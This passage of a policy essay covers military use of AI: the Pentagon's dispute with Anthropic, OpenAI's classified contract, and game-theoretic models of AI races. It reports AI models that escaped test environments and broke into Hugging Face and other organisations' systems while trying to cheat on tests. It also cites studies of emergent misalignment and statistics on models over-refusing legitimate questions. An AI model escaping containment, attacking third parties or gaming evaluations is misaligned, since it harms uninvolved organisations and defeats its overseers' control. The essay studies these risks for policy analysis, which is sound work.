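Soldiers also need answers that commercial models often refuse to give. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models. DeepSeek's R1 answered 67% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39% and GPT-5.2 answered 4%. The veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so the figures overstate how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary work. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models. Refusals are still a real problem, and not only for the military. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic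 had to help fix it.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic was willing to do military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had built the Claude Gov models for national security users, who could use them for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

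That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

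Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, if it did not give way by 5pm on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

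Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

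Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

- **California.** On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
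- **Washington, D.C.** On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

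Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon signed agreements on 1 May with seven other companies to put their AI on classified networks, DW reported. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that depending on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. Using several models protects the military if one fails or falls behind. It also makes each supplier easier to replace, so a supplier's refusal has less effect.

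Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. The $200 million contract was worth at most about one day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A lab that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income could not have taken that risk, and a government laboratory would have no contract to turn down.

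### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own classified deal on 27 February, hours after Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", and its specific limits are narrower than the red lines.

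OpenAI's Pentagon contract forbids the system from directing weapons independently only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that Sam Altman's description of the deal closely followed existing Pentagon policy and stopped short of Anthropic's limit. OpenAI says the contract holds the military to today's rules even if officials later relax them. The published extract supports this for the main directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but is less clear about other policies.

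OpenAI revised the surveillance terms on 2 March to rule out intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. However, a ban on intentional surveillance does not address Anthropic's worry that a model might gather more than its user intended.

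OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It runs the models only in the cloud, so the military cannot load them onto a drone. It also operates its own safeguards, with security-cleared staff to help oversee them.

| | Claude Gov before the ban | OpenAI's classified deployment, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Contract forbade mass surveillance | Contract forbids intentional surveillance |
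| Autonomous weapons | Contract forbade lethal autonomous warfare | Contract forbids them where law or policy requires human control |
| Safeguards during use | Recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Supplier's knowledge of use | Could not see prompts | Cleared staff work alongside the military |
| Supplier's power to intervene | Could not change or shut down a deployed model | Can change its safeguards, or end the contract if the government breaks it |

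Anthropic had stricter promises than OpenAI but no way to check them, while OpenAI kept more control over the system. If OpenAI's controls work as described, they could prevent more misuse than Anthropic's contract did. Outsiders cannot check whether they do, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract before releasing it, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports.

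### The clause about refusals

The Intercept obtained that contract through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, among more than 400 pages of documents. In one of these documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes the conflicting evidence about whether OpenAI accepted this request.

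OpenAI says that the clause came from an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the document marks it as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows OpenAI agreeing to a contract version with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

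OpenAI's denial confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but it remains unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to it. The answer matters because, as *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports, Altman also promised staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. That promise has little effect if the model has already learned to refuse almost nothing.

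### What else changes when a model stops refusing?

A developer can make a model refuse less by training it further on a small set of examples, called fine-tuning, or by editing its weights directly. FitzGerald and colleagues edited a military model that had answered only 3% of the veterans' questions, and it then answered almost 70%. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%, which suggests it stayed competent. The tests covered subjects such as military knowledge, science and mathematics, but did not examine whether the model had become more deceptive or harder to control.

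Experiments on fine-tuning give some reason to worry. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as clues about what sort of character it should play. Someone who writes dangerous code is probably malicious unless they have a good reason, such as needing it for a class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found evidence for this in a pattern of internal activity that existed before the fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during training cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to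 a model without the fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

If this explanation is right, how a military removes refusals could matter more than how many it removes. Training examples in which a medic asks about nerve agents and gets an answer from an official manual resemble the security course examples. Examples that reward obeying any request, with no context, might teach the model to play a worse character. This is a guess, since none of these experiments was designed to test military models.

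Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. They also found that the quick recovery reported after a little corrective training mostly disappeared when they controlled for answer length. The danger may therefore be less general than the first results suggested, and corrective training may be less reliable.

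Testing for the problem is difficult because the damage is uneven. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models across thirteen sets of training data and warns that two models with the same overall score can misbehave in entirely different ways. A military that accepted a model based on one score could miss the behaviour that mattered most. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps to predict which questions it will later answer badly, so testers could use it to decide where to look first.

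To catch such side effects, the Pentagon would have to repeat its safety tests each time it tuned a model. Hegseth's 30-day target leaves little time for that. His strategy also lists testing among the possible "blockers" to remove and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law.

### What the developer cannot see

Anthropic's commercial service can detect some harmful uses as they happen and sometimes block them. On Claude Gov, the company could not read prompts or see the risk scores the system recorded. The Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model without Anthropic's supervision, and Anthropic responded to whatever feedback they chose to give.

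Despite Hegseth's ban, US Central Command used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a March Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

This ignorance also makes loss of control harder to detect, because the developer cannot count on users to report that a model has started deceiving them. On a classified network, a soldier would have to notice the problem, realise the model was at fault, and have permission to tell the company. Even then, Anthropic could not have repaired the deployed model, and would have had to train a new one and wait for the Pentagon to approve it.

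The separation does improve security, because a company that cannot reach a deployed model cannot sabotage it, and neither can a spy who has broken into the company. Judge Lin relied on Anthropic's lack of access when she rejected the Pentagon's claim that the company might disable Claude during a war. OpenAI's arrangement gives up some of this protection in exchange for better oversight.

### The Pentagon's case

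Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not the head of an AI company. Defence officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance or for rushing autonomous weapons into use, and that they mainly objected to a private company dictating terms, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

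They also had a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But a commander under missile attack would hardly have time to call a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

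This is a good argument against letting a company intervene during a battle. It is less convincing as a defence of "all lawful uses", because some of the relevant limits are Pentagon policies, which officials can rewrite without a vote in Congress. If elected representatives should decide, Congress could put the limits into law, and suppliers would not need to impose their own. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was also partly a warning about its product, like an aircraft maker's stated maximum load, and giving such a warning does not claim authority over the military. But Anthropic had also said that dropping the limits would betray its values, and the Pentagon had more reason to resent that.

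Militaries also have strong reasons to want reliable models, since a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill their own troops. The directive cited in OpenAI's contract requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. The 2025 contracts paid the labs to forecast the risks of their upcoming models. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products.

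The Pentagon has weakened some of these protections. The Brennan Center says the department has sharply cut back its central testing of major weapons, and questions whether it can get the data it needs to monitor suppliers' systems. In his strategy, Hegseth tells commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

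## Do states care more about losing control of AI than companies do?

A government has more to lose than any company if an AI system escapes its operators, which makes Hegseth's preference for speed over alignment odd in one respect. A company can go bankrupt and leave other people with most of the damage, while a government has to deal with that damage and might also lose control of its own weapons and networks. But even a government that worries a great deal about losing control can rush AI development if it is frightened enough of a rival.

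### What six months of delay is worth

Suppose a developer can release a powerful model now or spend six more months testing it. It does better by waiting if

Δp × L > D + q × V

Here Δp is how much the extra testing lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and L is the part of the damage the developer would bear. D is the direct cost of the delay, such as lost profit. The last term matters mainly to states. In it, q is how much the delay raises the chance that a rival takes the lead, and V is how great a loss officials would consider that to be.

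In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, and testing would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. Waiting for the tests is then worth 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, to the world. A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so waiting is worth only $10 billion to its owners. It is worth $40 billion to a country that would suffer 40% of the damage.

| Developer | Value of waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
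|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $10 billion | $20 billion in lost profit | Release |
| State without a close rival | $40 billion | $5 billion in idle staff and equipment | Wait |
| State that fears a rival | $40 billion | $5 billion, plus $100 billion for the risk of falling behind | Release |
| State that underrates the danger | $4 billion | $5 billion | Release |

In the third row, the delay adds five percentage points to the chance that a rival takes the lead, which officials would regard as a $2 trillion loss. This state has four times as much at stake in the catastrophe as the company, yet it also chooses not to wait. It would wait only if its officials valued the loss of the lead at less than $700 billion. Nobody can measure that loss, so alarmed officials can set its value as high as they like.

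The state in the last row has no rival to fear, but its advisers think the tests would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. A government could easily underestimate the tests in this way. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the government is "playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025). An agency with a narrow mission could also undervalue the tests by counting only the damage to its own work.

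The formula somewhat understates how much companies care, since it counts only their owners' money. Executives would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and some of them plainly worry about it. The formula also overstates how much governments care, because a president facing an election may care little about damage ten years away. It is still a useful guide to what to look for in the evidence, namely whether officials believe the danger is real and how much they fear a rival by comparison.

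### What governments write

The Trump administration's main statement on AI, its Action Plan of July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" (reprinted with comments in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). Officials also concede in the plan that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier models well, and that this makes the models hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The plan proposes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make models easier to understand and control. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the programme but wanted it to cover topics that companies neglect, such as how AI agents interact.

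The DARPA programme could reduce the risk of loss of control, though the plan justifies it by the military's need for dependable tools. An army that cannot predict a model will hesitate to rely on it, which gives it a reason to fund the research, but it may stop paying once the model seems dependable enough for the job.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, is the obvious place for the American government to study loss of control. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and gave it new tasks, which are listed in a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). The list gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risk, and CAISI must also evaluate adversaries' systems. Executive Order 14409 narrowed the focus further, to cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's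 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the order as treating AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Neither description clearly covers a model that turns against its own operators.

American policy became more cautious in 2026. In May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as well as renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that put beating China ahead of guardrails. Testers looking for hacking skill may also notice a model that breaks out of its test environment. But the official documents mostly concern people who misuse AI and countries that might overtake America.

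Chinese officials have described loss of control more directly. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and advised developers to give people a way to halt a system in an emergency. President Xi Jinping has called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and his government repeated the call for human control after the Shenzhen talks with the United States in November 2026.

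The framework is only guidance, however. China's binding rules for developers deal largely with content, and companies must test public chatbots for politically forbidden answers before launching them. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also mean several things: that people can stop a machine, that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, or that the authorities can control what the public reads. A lab's model could be controllable in the last two senses even if people could not stop it.

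Britain put loss of control on the diplomatic agenda at its 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that listed "unintended issues of control" among the serious risks of frontier AI. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and talked more about crime and national security. The institute continued its research on loss of control, including tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers.

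### What companies write

Companies discuss loss of control more often than the American government does, and in more detail. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that decisions about the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that describe the AI abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each would require.

The frameworks have become weaker in some ways and stronger in others. Axios found that the leading labs have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. But in September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might resist their operators' attempts to change them or shut them down. Anthropic added tests for reckless behaviour after the incidents of summer 2026 and now backs "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Each company decided for itself what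 to promise, though California and the EU now require the largest developers to have some kind of plan.

OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that all frontier labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each one. They also wrote that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of their future. No American official document on AI contains an equally strong commitment.

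Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure. Before a model learns to answer questions, its developers train it to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if ten words were equally likely. Stronger models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum score that no lab could go below until it had met the conditions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure earlier that month and published OpenAI's own scores.

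Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released Anthropic's loss curve as well and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also noted that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

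A limit on pretraining loss alone might encourage labs that reach it to improve their models through more reinforcement learning, which could make loss of control more likely. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn its reward in ways its developers did not intend, and the OpenAI models that escaped in July were trying to cheat on a test.

The proposal also does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Until those details are settled, OpenAI can support limits without giving anything up. A shared limit would also hold back its competitors, which would suit a company whose revenue is growing more slowly than it hoped. Even so, OpenAI made a real concession by publishing loss curves, which labs rarely reveal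 and a classified state programme would almost certainly keep secret.

### What they spend

The British institute has the clearest budget, about £66 million a year, which covers misuse as well as loss of control. In July 2025 it also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research into keeping AI systems under control, with contributions from companies and other governments. The institute is one of the largest public bodies of its kind, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in as much as the institute's annual budget about every half-day.

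The American figures are lower. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. A year later, the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies worth up to $800 million in total. Some of that money paid for forecasts of the models' risks, and DARPA and the intelligence agencies also fund reliability research, though outsiders cannot total that spending. So the true gap is probably narrower, but the government has been willing to pay much more to use frontier models than to find out whether it can control them. China publishes no comparable figure.

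It is hard to tell whether companies spend more, because they rarely separate safety research from other work. OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it committed a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said it had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, which will make it easier to see if a similar promise fails there.

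It is also hard to infer a lab's motives from its total spending on safety research. Customers want models that follow instructions, so a company has commercial reasons to pay for much of the research that would help prevent loss of control. It might spend less if those customers left. A military would want obedient models too, but it might be less interested in publishing the results.

### Who acted in the summer of 2026

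In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case of AI models doing this to an uninvolved company without human direction. Other developers then found similar incidents in their own records. The table combines their chronology with dates from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from press reports.

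| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | OpenAI's models leave their test environment |
| 11–13 July | The models attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identifies its models as the attackers |
| 23 July | The White House says it is monitoring the situation; Anthropic begins searching its records and stops its cyber tests |
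| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the three organisations its models had entered |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute discloses an incident from its own tests; the White House discusses its unpublished review framework with the labs |

The companies were much quicker to disclose these incidents than to detect them. OpenAI took nine or ten days to discover that its models had escaped, and the victim had gone public by then (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its role within about three days of finding out. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was releasing preliminary findings early to help defenders.

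Anthropic published within a week of starting its search, but the oldest of its three incidents dated from April. The two victims it had reached had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. None of this would have become public so soon if OpenAI had kept quiet.

No federal law required either company to disclose what happened, and Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws too. Since the companies volunteered the information, they could also choose how to present it. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it withdrew that judgement and called its models' conduct reckless, because they had dismissed strong evidence that they were attacking real systems. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself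 in public, but for six weeks readers had only the more flattering version.

Anthropic has also given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its staff and records for an independent investigation of the incidents. But in a separate study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, while Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative to keep it from other AI developers. A government might withhold similar evidence to keep it from foreign rivals.

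OpenAI gave up more in its next steps. In August it paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026)). In September, after another agent escaped during training, it again paused training of its latest models (The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026)). It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The simple model of a company predicts that it would not wait, but a public failure makes waiting more attractive, because it raises the company's own estimate of the danger and gives customers and courts a reason to punish a second failure.

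The pauses also have less flattering explanations. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) notes that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Training less would have freed some of that capacity. Covino and colleagues also cite press reports that people had warned OpenAI beforehand that its approach to training could lead to such an incident.

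### How governments responded

The White House's first public response, two days after OpenAI's announcement, was modest. An official told Reuters that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen). Within days, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed a bill that would create accredited auditors and a new Commerce Department post to oversee AI security, according to the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. On 9 September Axios reported that Congress, unlike the EU, had still not passed any law on reporting AI incidents and that the White House framework contained no public rules for such reporting.

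A month before the Hugging Face attack, the same administration had forced two Anthropic models off the market over the risk of misuse. When OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, the government issued no publicly known orders. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic's models were on sale to the public while OpenAI had already contained its own. Officials may also have put pressure on OpenAI in private. Still, the difference in response fits the pattern in the documents and budgets, where misuse and foreign competition get more attention than loss of control.

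Lack of knowledge may explain as much as lack of concern. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". A Semafor columnist argued that the government did not really have methods for judging models yet, though some people suspected it of hiding them. If the columnist is right, the United States in 2026 resembled both the state in the last row of the first table and the one that fears a rival. More expertise would help with the lack of knowledge but not necessarily with the fear of a rival.

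The British institute, by contrast, published its own mistakes, as the companies did, although it is part of a government and works closely with the security services. Britain is the only one of the three governments whose statements, spending and conduct all show a steady concern with loss of control. It is also the only one without a frontier developer of its own to protect, since Google owns DeepMind, the leading lab in London, so it loses little by being cautious. If the British government were funding a frontier model and falling behind, it might sound more like the US government.

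The first three labs to disclose such incidents were all American, so the summer's events provide little evidence about how China's government would react. It has written about loss of control more explicitly than the American government has, but outsiders have not seen it delay a model for that reason.

Hugging Face and OpenAI were free to disclose the attack and who was responsible for it. If the models had belonged to a classified programme, Hugging Face would probably still have noticed the attack. It might have concluded that a foreign government was spying on it, and the officials who knew the truth would have had a security reason to stay silent. The same mistake would be far more dangerous if escaped models entered a rival military's networks.

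## Does framing AI as a race make developers cut safety?

Race framing can make officials more afraid of a rival, because it describes AI development as a contest in which coming second would be disastrous. Chinese labs do compete with American ones, but how bad it would be to finish a few months behind them is a matter of judgement, and a modest change in that judgement can greatly affect safety.

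### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

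A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Framing AI as a race amounts to claiming that e is close to 1.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. In equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing only its own choice, both pick the same safety level and each wins half the time. To find that level, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

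Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it es. The total gain is therefore ε × es/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/2. The team has no reason to move when the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/2e

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the equilibrium is the smaller of 1 and μ/2e.

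With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With e = 0.5, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. The two cases differ only in how the teams feel about losing. More enmity never makes anyone safer in this model, though real developers would not switch so neatly from reckless to perfectly safe.

A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Adding teams raises the risk. When μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams instead of two.

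*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case of enmity, in which each player's leaders believe that coming second would be an infinite loss. It is then rational for them to dismantle their safeguards and go as fast as they can, even if the loss would actually be finite.

### Is it safer not to know how close a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

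| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks, because it would probably lose if it were careful. If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, capped at 1. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions.

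This supports secrecy less than it first appears to, because the safest teams in the table don't know their own capability, and classification rules can't stop a lab from knowing how good its own model is. Secrecy can only hide a lab's capability from its rivals. That lowers the risk when μ = 2 and e = 1, makes no difference when μ = 1 and e = 1, and raises the risk when e falls to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

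Later models narrow the case for secrecy further. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck, so the team with the best score is more likely to win but not certain to. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their main example, it becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, gives about a 65% chance of winning.

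Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had converged, and the American government greatly increased its spending. The AI race may already be fairly decisive, because scaling turns money into capability more predictably than most research does.

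Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, fear of disaster can make both slow down without a government forcing them to, and in between, either outcome is possible. If firms can hide their newest models for a while, slowing down is harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. A company eventually has to release its model to earn money from it, but a classified programme could hide one for years.

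Trust matters as well as enmity. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which suspects that the other might never stop racing. When the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster, even if both would have preferred to stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, since a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may wait for the rival to stop first. Race framing that portrays the other side as never willing to stop would therefore be dangerous even if it left enmity unchanged.

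### What if the prize is no longer money?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from competition. Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a shared rule held them to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

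Those figures depend on invented inputs, including the 75% starting danger, so they are not forecasts. Gan's more useful result is about why labs take the extra risk. A lab might rush because it bears only part of the damage from a catastrophe, or because it wants to win commercial leadership. The contest for leadership explains 65% of the extra risk, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. That share falls to 44% if the starting danger is 25%.

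If commercial returns faded, this prize would shrink and labs would have less reason to hurry. But if a government believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, it would create a new prize, perhaps a much larger one, and the pressure to hurry would ease little.

Gan also finds that if all labs published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late and hold some work back, and what they did publish would help foreign competitors. A classified state programme would rule out even this partial sharing.

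### How people behave when they fall behind

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly, but frightened people often don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers to play an AI race. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or choose Unsafe to advance one and a half steps and earn more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

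Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but found no significant difference. A player's general appetite for risk didn't predict much either. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the other player had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was less robust.

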